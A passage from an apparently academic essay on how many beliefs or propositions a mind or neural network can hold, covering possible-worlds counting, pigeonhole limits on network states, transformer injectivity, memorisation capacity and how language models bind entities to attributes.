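Now take a believer who is sure that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru but has no idea whether John is asleep. She has ruled out six worlds and left two open, one with John asleep and one with John awake. In the standard logic of belief, which Parikh sets out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, a person believes whatever is true in every world she leaves open. A proposition that she believes must therefore contain both open worlds, while each of the other six may be in or out:

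2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2^6 = 64 propositions

Of the other 192 propositions, 64 are false in both open worlds, so she rejects them. The remaining 128, including "John is asleep", are true in one open world and false in the other, so she has no opinion about them.

She doesn't need 64 records to have 64 beliefs. Eight marks are enough, one for each world, to show whether she has ruled it out. Two stored sentences, one about Greg and one about Laura, would also do. The total changes as she learns more:

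| What she is sure of | Worlds left open | Propositions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2^0 = 1 |
| Greg lives in Italy | 4 | 2^4 = 16 |
| Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru | 2 | 2^6 = 64 |
| The same, and John is asleep | 1 | 2^7 = 128 |

The single belief in the top row is the proposition true in all eight worlds, which can be stated as "John is either asleep or not." When the believer learns about Laura, she gains 48 beliefs at once.

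Suppose instead that propositions are like sentences, so that each "and Greg lives in Italy" we add to "Greg lives in Italy" makes a new proposition. We can keep adding repetitions forever. If the believer still believes everything that is true in both open worlds, she has infinitely many beliefs, although nothing about her has changed. Someone who prefers sentence-like propositions can avoid this by saying that the believer believes only the sentences she has stored or could quickly accept. The infinity therefore depends on both how we distinguish propositions and which of them we say she believes.

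There are only eight worlds here, so sets of worlds give only finitely many beliefs. For the number of planets, we need a possible world for each whole number, since there could have been 9 planets or 9 million. Someone who is sure that there are eight leaves only one of these worlds open and believes every proposition that contains it. These propositions include "fewer than 9", "fewer than 10", "an even number" and every other set of whole numbers with 8 in it. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no procedure can list all sets of whole numbers, and his proof also works for just the sets that contain 8. Sentences of finite length can be listed, from the shortest to the longest. On this way of counting, she therefore has more beliefs than there are sentences to express them, and all of them could depend on one stored "8".

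Both views of propositions have problems. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, all mathematical truths are the same proposition, because each is true in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the examples "1 + 1 = 2" and "The cosine of 0 is 1". On this view, a child who believes the first already believes the second. By the same reasoning, everyone believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, including people who have never heard of division. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. Believing that the sentence "The cosine of 0 is 1" is true is different from believing that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is true, since the words could have had other meanings. Few philosophers have accepted this reply.

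Sets of worlds represent partial understanding better than sentences do. Stalnaker discusses a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she knows what doctors do. If her belief is a sentence that she either has or lacks, it's hard to say when she starts to believe it. With sets of worlds, we can say that she has ruled out some, but not all, of the situations in which her father isn't a doctor, and rules out more as she grows up.

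### Reading beliefs from a map

Some philosophers, including Lewis, have proposed that beliefs are stored in something more like a map than a list of sentences. On this view, asking how many beliefs a person has is like asking how many facts a map shows. A map of the solar system with eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on, without a separate label for any of these facts, so we can read as many beliefs from one map as we like.

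One change to a map can also affect many beliefs. If we move a mountain 5 km north on a map, we also change its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the nearest oasis. If we edit the stored sentence "The mountain is 15 km north of the river" to say 20 km, the sentences about the coast and the oasis stay the same until someone works out the consequences. People often seem to update such beliefs without effort, which favours the view that beliefs are stored like maps.

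But people don't always update everything, and inconsistent beliefs are hard to represent on a map. Someone planning a walk may believe that the mountain is north of the river, yet believe that it is south of the river when she describes the view from her window. Two stored sentences can contradict each other, but a single map has to put the mountain in one place. A defender of maps can reply that this person has two maps and uses them on different occasions. We then need to know how many maps she has, how they are connected and which of them a given belief comes from. Her beliefs still don't each need a separate record, but we can no longer say that she has just one map.

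### Patterns of behaviour instead of records

Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, and that it is a mistake to look for beliefs among stored items, whether sentences or maps. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry easily and calms down slowly, and her hot temper is not some further thing inside her. Similarly, a person believes that there is beer in the fridge if she fits a certain pattern well enough: she tends to look there when she wants a beer, offer it to thirsty guests, feel surprised if it has gone and conclude that there is beer in the house.

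We can ask whether a believer fits the pattern for any given belief, and Schwitzgebel says that the number of such patterns is indefinitely large. For example, we know roughly how someone who believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard would behave, although probably nobody had considered the idea before. But some of these questions have no yes-or-no answer. Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a kind of beer, so he fits only part of the pattern for believing that there is beer in his fridge. We have no rule for deciding whether to count this as one of his beliefs.

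A long-standing objection is that no belief has its own pattern of behaviour. Someone who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off the rain and wants to stay dry. To describe the pattern for one belief, we have to mention other beliefs and desires, so we can't explain what belief is purely in terms of behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts this and includes feelings and private thoughts in his patterns. His account can then describe Joe well, but it doesn't reduce beliefs to anything simpler.

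In a doctoral dissertation, Kaye (1990) explained belief in terms of representations without requiring people to store one for every belief. On his account, to have a belief is to be disposed to use a suitable representation in reasoning and making decisions. Cynthia can therefore believe there are fewer than 100 bottles in her fridge without having stored that sentence, provided she would use such a representation when it mattered.

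Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson also start from behaviour, but they focus on how an observer can interpret it. For Dennett, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational and as having that belief. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food, we can make sense of all this by supposing that she thinks a hurricane may be coming, a pattern that a list of her movements would not reveal.

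Dennett compares beliefs to the equator, which we can use to say truly where a country is, even though no line is painted on the ground. His comparison suggests that the number of beliefs someone has depends on how finely we describe her outlook. The number of lines of latitude that cross Africa similarly depends on how finely we divide the degrees, although the shape of Africa doesn't depend on us. We can therefore describe Heddy's outlook with a few beliefs or with thousands. Dennett and Davidson also hold that two incompatible sets of beliefs may fit someone's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set she really has.

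This approach can credit people with too many beliefs because it treats them as rational. The rules of chess settle whether White can always force a win, and a perfectly rational player who knew the rules would know the answer, but no actual person does. An interpreter therefore has to allow for the limits of human reasoning by deciding how far a particular person would follow the consequences of her beliefs. The same decision caused trouble for the idea of quick derivation.

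### Beliefs and states

On several of these accounts, a single finite state can therefore be enough for infinitely many beliefs. For example, one stored "8" settles every question about whether there are fewer than *N* planets. Someone who rejects most implicit beliefs will count far fewer beliefs in the same person, but that is a disagreement about how to describe that person's state and doesn't change how much is stored.

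The number of states does limit how many overall sets of beliefs a person could have. The three facts about Greg, Laura and John give eight possible worlds, and a consistent outlook leaves at least one of them open, so there are 2^8 − 1 = 255 consistent outlooks. A believer who could have any of them would need at least 255 distinguishable states. This holds even if we count sentence-like propositions and credit her with infinitely many beliefs in each state.

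## How many internal states a finite network can be in

The argument that 255 consistent outlooks require at least 255 states applies to any mind or machine. Suppose that a network has *N* distinguishable states, and that what it represents depends on its state alone. Each state then fixes one total content, meaning everything the network represents at that moment. Different states may have the same total content, so *N* states carry at most *N* total contents. This is an application of the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole.

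The limit applies to the number of total contents, not the number of propositions, because one total content may include infinitely many propositions, as with the stored "8".

Alan Turing relied on a similar limit in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the paper that introduced Turing machines. He described a person calculating with pencil and paper and assumed that she needs only finitely many "states of mind". If there were infinitely many, he argued, some would be so alike that she would confuse them. The counting argument likewise concerns only distinguishable states, because a system can't use a difference too small to affect anything it does.

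Physics also sets a limit for brains. Jacob Bekenstein derived a bound in 1981 on the information that a region of limited size and energy can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*, the bound is

bits ≤ 2π*RE* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2)

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A brain-sized sphere with a radius of 6.7 cm and a mass of 1.5 kg can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, which allows 2^(2.6 × 10^42) states. Nearly all of these would differ only in ways that make no difference to thought, but the number is finite whatever the right theory of the brain may be.

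### Four states for two neurons

A network with two neurons is small enough for us to list every state. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe one in which each neuron has the value 0 or 1 and stands for a proposition. If we choose propositions about Greg and Laura, the states have these meanings:

| State | Greg lives in Italy | Laura lives in Peru |
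|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | false |
| (0, 1) | false | true |
| (1, 0) | true | false |
| (1, 1) | true | true |

No state specifies whether John is asleep, so each state represents a set of possible worlds, including some where he is asleep and some where he is awake.

Two facts allow four situations and therefore 2^4 − 1 = 15 consistent outlooks. One of these is being sure about Greg but undecided about Laura, and the network has no state for it. We could assign (0, 1) to this outlook, but then we would lose the meaning (0, 1) had before. Representing all 15 outlooks would require four such neurons, since three give only eight states.

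The two neurons also affect each other, so the state changes from step to step. Wherever this network starts, it ends up alternating between (1, 1) and (0, 0). d'Avila Garcez and Odense interpret the network as a whole by pooling the situations that belong to these recurring states. On their reading, the network encodes the proposition that Greg lives in Italy if and only if Laura lives in Peru, which no single state encodes. In an earlier paper, *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (2022), they compare this kind of alternation to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.

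The counting argument still holds after this change, but it now applies to whole sequences of states. With fixed weights and no new input, the starting state determines every later state. Four starting states therefore produce at most four sequences, which have at most four contents between them.

A more worrying problem is that anyone can assign any meanings to the states. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar under some assignment of the program's states to the wall's. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that a network with only one stable state could likewise "encode" any body of knowledge in any logic. They want the assignment to fit the network's structure and the data it learns from, but note that nobody has yet produced general conditions for a good fit. The count doesn't depend on solving this problem, because any one assignment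 gives four states at most four contents.

A finite network could have more meanings than states only if the same state could mean different things on different occasions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez rule this out by definition, because they require states whose visible neurons have the same values to have the same meaning. Visible neurons are the ones researchers interpret, while hidden neurons only help with the computation. A network can therefore have far fewer meanings than states. For example, a network of three on-off neurons has eight states, but if two of the neurons are hidden, it has at most two meanings.

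### When the surroundings change the content

Many philosophers reject the assumption that content depends on the state alone. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and oceans contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth both think "There is water in the ocean". If we ignore the water in their own bodies, they are in the same internal state. But her thought is about H₂O and her double's is about XYZ, so the same state has two different contents. The view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings is called externalism.

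Chalmers expects the same to hold for AI systems if externalism is correct. Suppose two people who know different Gregs each type "Greg lives in Italy" into the same language model. If the model does its arithmetic the same way both times, its activations are identical. Yet on an externalist view, it represents a fact about one Greg in the first conversation and about the other Greg in the second. If there are *K* relevantly different surroundings, *N* states can have up to *N* × *K* total contents, so the number of possible contents is unlimited if the number of surroundings is.

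Chalmers suggests several ways for interpreters to deal with this. They can include facts about the environment when working out what a system represents. They can also use only narrow content, which depends solely on the system's internal state. For Greg, this would be something like "the person called Greg in this conversation lives in Italy". Or they can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks would rarely lose much explanatory power.

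The limit of *N* therefore holds for narrow content but not for content that depends on the environment. But the additional contents don't let the model do anything new. If its state and the next words it receives are the same in both conversations, it will give the same reply, or choose from the same probabilities. It can't treat the two Gregs differently until one of the users says something that makes its state differ between the conversations.

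### More prompts than vectors

The numbers are much larger for a transformer, but the calculation is just as simple. Suppose that the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, consists of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each. (Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has vectors of this size.)

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

2^65,536 ≈ 10^19,728 possible vectors

If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

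50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

There are about 10^15,029 times as many vectors as prompts of this length. Each prompt leads to only one final vector, so most of the vectors can't come from any of these prompts.

With longer prompts, the vectors eventually run out. A free choice among 50,000 tokens is worth log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.61 bits, and

65,536 ÷ 15.61 ≈ 4,198

So there are more prompts of 4,199 tokens than vectors, and at least two of these prompts must share a final vector. Many current models accept much longer prompts. The argument doesn't show which two prompts share a vector, and since nearly all sequences of 4,199 tokens are gibberish, the two may never come up in practice.

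Two prompts with the same final vector would have the same probabilities for the next token. The network as a whole would still be in a different state for each prompt, because it also stores the vectors for earlier tokens, and the vector that enters the first layer at each position identifies the token there. Once the model has added a token, attention can draw on the earlier tokens' vectors, so the two texts may continue differently.

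### A theorem that seems to rule this out

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, appear to prove the opposite. They prove that standard transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same final vector. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 if the weights start at random values.

The result is surprising because some parts of a transformer map different vectors to the same output. One common rescaling step subtracts the average of the numbers in a vector, so it gives the same output for (1, 2) and (2, 3). *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are therefore not invertible for arbitrary inputs, only for restricted ones. Nikolaou and colleagues consider only the finitely many token sequences up to a fixed length.

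A toy model with a single weight *w* shows how the proof works. Suppose it turns one prompt into the number *w*² and another into *w* + 2. The two prompts produce the same number only if *w*² = *w* + 2, which is true for *w* = 2 and *w* = −1. If *w* is a random real number between −5 and 5, the probability that it is exactly 2 or −1 is zero.

For a real transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the final vectors of two prompts. This quantity depends so smoothly on the weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final vectors. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a final vector is still zero. They also show that a training step can't map a set of weights that has volume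 to one that has none, so training almost surely doesn't make two prompts share a final vector either.

Rounding changes the result for the toy model. If *w* can only be a whole number from −5 to 5, it has a 2 in 11 chance of being 2 or −1. Rounding the outputs creates further collisions. With *w* = 2.1, the exact outputs 4.41 and 4.1 both round to 4.

The theorem and the pigeonhole argument are therefore compatible, because the theorem is about real numbers, which allow infinitely many vectors, while the pigeonhole argument is about the 16-bit numbers that computers use. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, or rounding to fewer bits, as a way to produce collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from final vectors to the probabilities that a model computes from them, and acknowledges the same difference between real numbers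 and a computer's rounded ones.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. In each of six models, they compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting vectors. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

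This is good evidence that models give different ordinary prompts different vectors, even when the numbers are rounded. It is little evidence about the collisions that must exist among very long prompts. If a model assigned its 10^19,728 vectors to prompts at random, the chance of a collision among 5 billion pairs would be about 1 in 10^19,718.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, studied how much rounding it takes to make prompts collide. Rounding moves each number by at most half a step. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the whole vector therefore moves by at most √4,096 × ½ = 32 steps, and two vectors can't merge if they are more than 64 steps apart. He ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts and then rounded the final token's vector at each layer. With 16 or 8 bits per number he found no collisions, but with 4 bits there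 were 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

Even at 4 bits, there are 2^16,384 possible vectors for at most 100,000 prompts, so these collisions must have occurred because the vectors were close together compared with the size of the rounding steps. The rounding method contributed, since von Strauss set the steps in each layer by its largest value, and a few extreme values can make the steps too coarse for all the others. Still, the result shows that the number of bit patterns can be far larger than the number of states a network keeps apart in practice.

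A separate state for every prompt also doesn't mean that the model represents everything about the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from a model's activations by trying tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches. It exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts in GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the final vector alone is enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient method for recovering the text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something, the information isn't missing.

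If carrying information is enough for representation, the final vector represents every detail of the prompt, including how many times the letter "e" occurs. If the model must also use the information, the vector may represent much less, because many of these details may never affect what the model does.

### What a transformer can write

We can also count states by their effects. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, consider a transformer that always chooses the most probable next token. They assume that its vectors stay within a distance *r* of zero and that it can't distinguish inputs within the same small cell of width *ε*. A prompt of *m* vectors with *d* numbers each can then lead to at most

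(1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*dm*) different texts

Their prompts can contain any vectors, even ones that match no token. In our example, a vector has at most 2^65,536 settings, so one vector isn't enough to produce every possible text of more than about 4,198 tokens. Ordinary prompts are much more limited. There are 50,000^10 ten-token prompts, so they can lead to at most one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token texts.

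Meyer and colleagues found experimentally that the limit was within a factor of ten of what the models could do. Their work helps explain an earlier result by Kuratov and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a single trained vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens of text. We calculate a limit of about 3,860 tokens for that model, given its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a vector of 16-bit numbers. The comparison is rough because real text is partly predictable, which makes it easier to reproduce than arbitrary tokens.

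### Networks with unlimited digits

All these limits disappear if a network can use numbers with any number of digits. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine, including its endless tape. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every step.

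The network stores the tape in the digits of its activations. Suppose that a neuron has the value *x* and we want it to remember another 0 or 1. We can use these rules:

to add a 0: new *x* = *x*/4 + 1/4

to add a 1: new *x* = *x*/4 + 3/4

If we start from zero and append the digits 1, 0 and 1, the value becomes 3/4, then 7/16 and then 55/64. We can read the digits back in reverse order, because the last digit is 1 if the value is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. 55/64 is above 1/2, so the last digit is 1, and 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16 recovers the previous value. 7/16 is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0, and 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4 recovers the value after the first digit. One neuron can store a list of digits of any length in this way.

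Each new digit needs two more binary places, so a neuron with 16 binary places can store eight digits, and rounding destroys the ninth. A more efficient code could store more, but 16 bits can distinguish at most 2^16 = 65,536 input histories. A recurrent network with finite precision and no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, as the two-neuron network does.

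Siegelmann and Sontag also considered networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers. Such a network can solve problems that no Turing machine can, but only because the infinitely many digits of a weight can encode the answers in advance. A weight with finite precision has too few digits to hold them all.

### Fixed depth and written notes

Transformers are also limited by their number of layers. A model applies the same fixed number of layers for each new token, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce that token.

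Suppose someone shuffles five labelled cups many times, and we have to work out their final order from a list of the shuffles. The cups have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to store the current one. Finding the final order is difficult because each order depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, even if its precision grows slowly with the length of the prompt. Most computer scientists believe that no such circuits can track the cups through lists of every length, but nobody has proved it.

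A model can get around this limit by writing down the order after each shuffle and reading it back before the next. Writing out intermediate steps before answering is called chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, a transformer can solve every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve by reading its input once, including the problem of the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The written steps serve the same purpose as the paper in Turing's account of a person calculating, who has a limited number of states but can keep adding notes.

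These results let the precision increase with the length of the text, but a model with 16-bit numbers has fixed precision. In *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Li and Wang proved that fixed precision is enough to simulate any Turing machine if the model can look back far enough, but their construction needs attention that can pick out exactly the right earlier token at any distance. Meyer and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion for attention that takes a weighted average of earlier tokens. They find that, with fixed precision, no prompt of any length can make the model produce nearly any of the texts beyond a certain length. In an average over a million tokens, replacing one token may change the result by only about a millionth. Rounding can remove that change, and the model then can't use its notes as memory if it can't read the relevant part.

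Existing models can also take into account only a limited amount of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 100,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100,000 ≈ 10^469,897 possible full-length texts. A model together with its notes therefore has far more possible states than one final vector does, but the number is still finite.

### Bits stored in the weights

The counts so far have been for a network with fixed weights. We can also ask how many different collections of facts the weights could store. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights can store at most 128 billion bits. Two groups have measured how much of this capacity training can fill.

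Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each person had one of 2 genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers:

2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 combinations

log₂(2.1 × 10^14) ≈ 47.6 bits per person

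They used the accuracy of the models' predictions to calculate how many of these bits the models had learned. The maximum was about 2 bits per parameter (roughly, a weight) across a wide range of model sizes. To reach it, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training. A model that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the amount stored to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

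Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers used larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could memorise about 51,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the memory used per parameter but raised the amount memorised by only about 9%, from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

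The two figures differ partly because the models had different tasks. To learn a biography, a model has to connect a name with details that appear in differently worded texts, whereas each random sequence is repeated exactly. Neither figure is an absolute limit, since a model trained with a better method might store more. Both groups used models that are small by current standards, and the ratio may be different for larger ones.

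If the ratio of 2 bits per parameter holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store 16 billion bits. At 47.6 bits each, this is enough for about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, or somewhat fewer if the model also stores their names. It can store a larger number of simpler facts, since recording which of 16 countries a person lives in takes only 4 bits.

These estimates are for unrelated facts. A model needs no separate storage for answers it can work out. D'Avila Garcez and Odense give the example of a network that takes two images of handwritten digits and outputs whether the first digit is smaller. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a pixel can have 256 shades of grey, there are 256^1,568 ≈ 10^3,776 pairs of images, and the network has an answer for each pair. At 2 bits per parameter, a network that stored these answers as unrelated yes-or-no facts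 would need about 5 × 10^3,775 parameters.

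## Whether neural networks build representations from parts

A network that could build propositions from parts, as people do according to the productivity argument, would not need to store each one separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could do this, and in their 1988 paper they mainly argued against networks as models of the mind.

### A dilemma for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared neural networks with classical systems, such as Turing machines and ordinary computer programs, which work on strings of symbols. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) identify two properties that the 1988 paper found in classical systems but not in networks. The first is that complex representations contain simpler ones, as the string "Greg is asleep and Laura is out" contains the string "Greg is asleep". The second is that operations respond to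 the structure of a representation, so one operation can extract half of any sentence that joins two others with "and".

Some networks of the 1980s had one unit for each concept or proposition. Suppose such a network has a unit for "Greg is asleep and Laura is out" that activates another unit for "Greg is asleep". The inference is correct, but neither unit is part of the other. Someone could cut this connection and leave in place the one from "John is asleep and Mary is out" to "John is asleep". The network would then make one inference but not another of exactly the same form.

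Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, nothing explains why a thinker who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If they do have parts, and the network's operations respond to them, then the network merely implements a classical system. The symbols would then explain the thinking, and psychology could ignore the units, just as someone learning to use a word processor can ignore its transistors. A list of the network's symbols and rules would also catalogue everything it could represent by combining them.

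Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical system, so nothing about networks in general prevents them from having structured representations. Chalmers made this point against Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990. Woydt and colleagues answer that a single such network proves little, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that someone could build one. It would count against their view if ordinary training reliably produced such networks.

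### Multiplying roles by fillers

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described vectors that have structure without containing separate symbols. Adding the vectors for two people doesn't capture who loves whom. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both give the sum (4, 3).

Smolensky's solution was to give each role a vector too. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). To put a person (the filler) into a role, we multiply each number in the role's vector by each number in the person's vector. Mathematicians call the result a tensor product. We then add the products:

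John as lover: (1, 2, 1, 2)

Mary as loved one: (3, 1, −3, −1)

John loves Mary: (4, 3, −2, 1)

If Mary is the lover and John the loved one, the products are (3, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 2, −1, −2), and their sum is (4, 3, 2, −1). The two thoughts now have different vectors, and we can recover who loves whom. To find the lover in (4, 3, −2, 1), we add the last two numbers to the first two, which gives (2, 4), and halve the result to get (1, 2), or John. To find the loved one, we subtract instead, which gives (6, 2), and halve the result to get (3, 1), or Mary. This recovers the vectors exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles. A fuller version would include a role for the relation, filled here by "loves".

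Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that no part of (4, 3, −2, 1) stands for John. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but each of the four numbers in the sum depends on both people. They argued that a part that isn't there can't cause anything, so it can't explain systematicity.

An experiment that Chalmers published in 1990 is evidence against this. He used one network to compress sentences into vectors and trained another to turn the vector for a sentence like "John loves Mary" into the vector for "Mary is loved by John". The second network did this without first unpacking the sentence into words, and it also worked for sentences it had not been trained on. Its processing therefore depended on who filled which role, although the vector contained no separate symbol for John. Chalmers's sentences came from a very small artificial language, so the experiment shows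 that networks can work this way but not that they usually do.

Smolensky's scheme also allows thoughts about thoughts, because a whole vector can fill a role. In "Laura believes that John loves Mary", the vector for "John loves Mary" fills the role of what Laura believes. But each product is longer than the vectors it combines. If a name takes 50 numbers and there are three roles, a simple thought takes 3 × 50 = 150 numbers and a thought about that thought takes 450. The next levels take 1,350, 4,050 and 12,150, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold only four levels. Later schemes compress the products into a vector of fixed length, but this adds noise, which grows with the number of items.

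### The mark that ties Greg to Italy

Smolensky designed his vectors by hand, but a language model has to learn some way of keeping track of who lives where. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tried to find out what it learns. They gave LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, short passages saying that two people lived in the capitals of two countries, then asked which city one of them lived in.

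Their hypothesis was that the model adds the same abstract mark, which they called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In a passage about Greg in Italy and Laura in Peru, this gives four vectors:

vector at "Greg" = Greg + name mark 1

vector at "Italy" = Italy + country mark 1

vector at "Laura" = Laura + name mark 2

vector at "Peru" = Peru + country mark 2

The model determines where Greg lives by matching his mark to a country's mark. The marks record only which pair came first and which came second, not anything particular to Greg or Italy.

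Nobody can observe a mark on its own, but the difference between two marks is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the average vector at the second name over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first name. The people differ from sample to sample and roughly cancel out, which leaves name mark 2 minus name mark 1. Adding this difference to the vector at "Greg" and subtracting it from the vector at "Laura" should swap their marks, so that the model places Greg in Peru's capital. These were the results, scored against the original passage:

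| Marks swapped | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The bottom row is the most convincing because the second swap cancelled the first, as the hypothesis predicts. If the swaps had only damaged the vectors, two would have done more damage than one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

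In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors instead of the marks. They changed the information the model receives about each token's position so that the two names exchanged places. The model's answers hardly changed, so it was matching marks rather than pairing each name with the nearest country.

The model also seems to use the same marks for different subjects. Feng and Steinhardt erased the model's own marks in passages about three people and three countries, which reduced its accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added marks taken from other tasks. Marks from passages about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, and marks from a task about fruit restored it to 80%, compared with 88% for marks from the original task. Marks from a task with short biographies raised it to only 47%. If the model stored each sentence separately in a table, we would have no reason to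 expect a mark from a sentence about a green square to tie a person to a country.

Some blends of two marks also worked as marks, but the model confused pairs whose marks were close together. If each pair needs a mark far enough from all the others, only a limited number of pairs will fit. The experiment didn't measure how many.

Smolensky's products would let a single vector hold the whole scene about Greg and Laura, but additive marks would not. If we add up the four vectors for the passage, we get Greg + Italy + Laura + Peru plus all four marks, and the total would be the same if Greg lived in Peru and Laura in Italy. Adding marks works only because the transformer keeps the four vectors separate, one at each token.

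### Reading whole propositions

If the marks are in the activations, a researcher should be able to use them to read off propositions. Feng and colleagues built propositional probes for this purpose, in the closed world with 60 names and 71 attributes. For a passage that begins "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", the probes work as follows:

1. A name probe goes through the vectors at layer 20 and reports a name or "no name" for each token. It finds Greg and Laura.
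2. A country probe does the same for countries and finds Italy and Peru. Two more probes look for foods and occupations.
3. For each country, food or occupation, the method compares the vector at that token with the vector at each name. It considers only the directions that carry the marks, which together form the binding subspace, and picks the name with the greater similarity. For Italy, this should be Greg.
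4. It outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The difficult part was finding the binding subspace. Feng and colleagues first moved the marks of both pairs to the point halfway between them, after which the model gave each of the two countries a probability of about 50%. For each pair of directions, they then calculated how much a small change to the vectors at the names along one direction and to the vectors at the countries along the other would raise the probability of the right answer. Only matching directions restore the binding. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap people's countries without changing anything else. The calculations used only passages about two people, but swaps involving a third person also worked. A more standard method, which searched for directions that swapped the first two people, failed to swap the second and third.

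GPT-3.5 rewrote the simple test passages as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish. The researchers trained the probes only on the simple passages. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person. In the table, "All six" is the share of passages for which the output was exactly the six propositions in the passage. "Overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of different propositions in the output and the passage combined. For example, if the output has five correct propositions and one wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or 71%.

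| Passages | All six, probes | All six, asking | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
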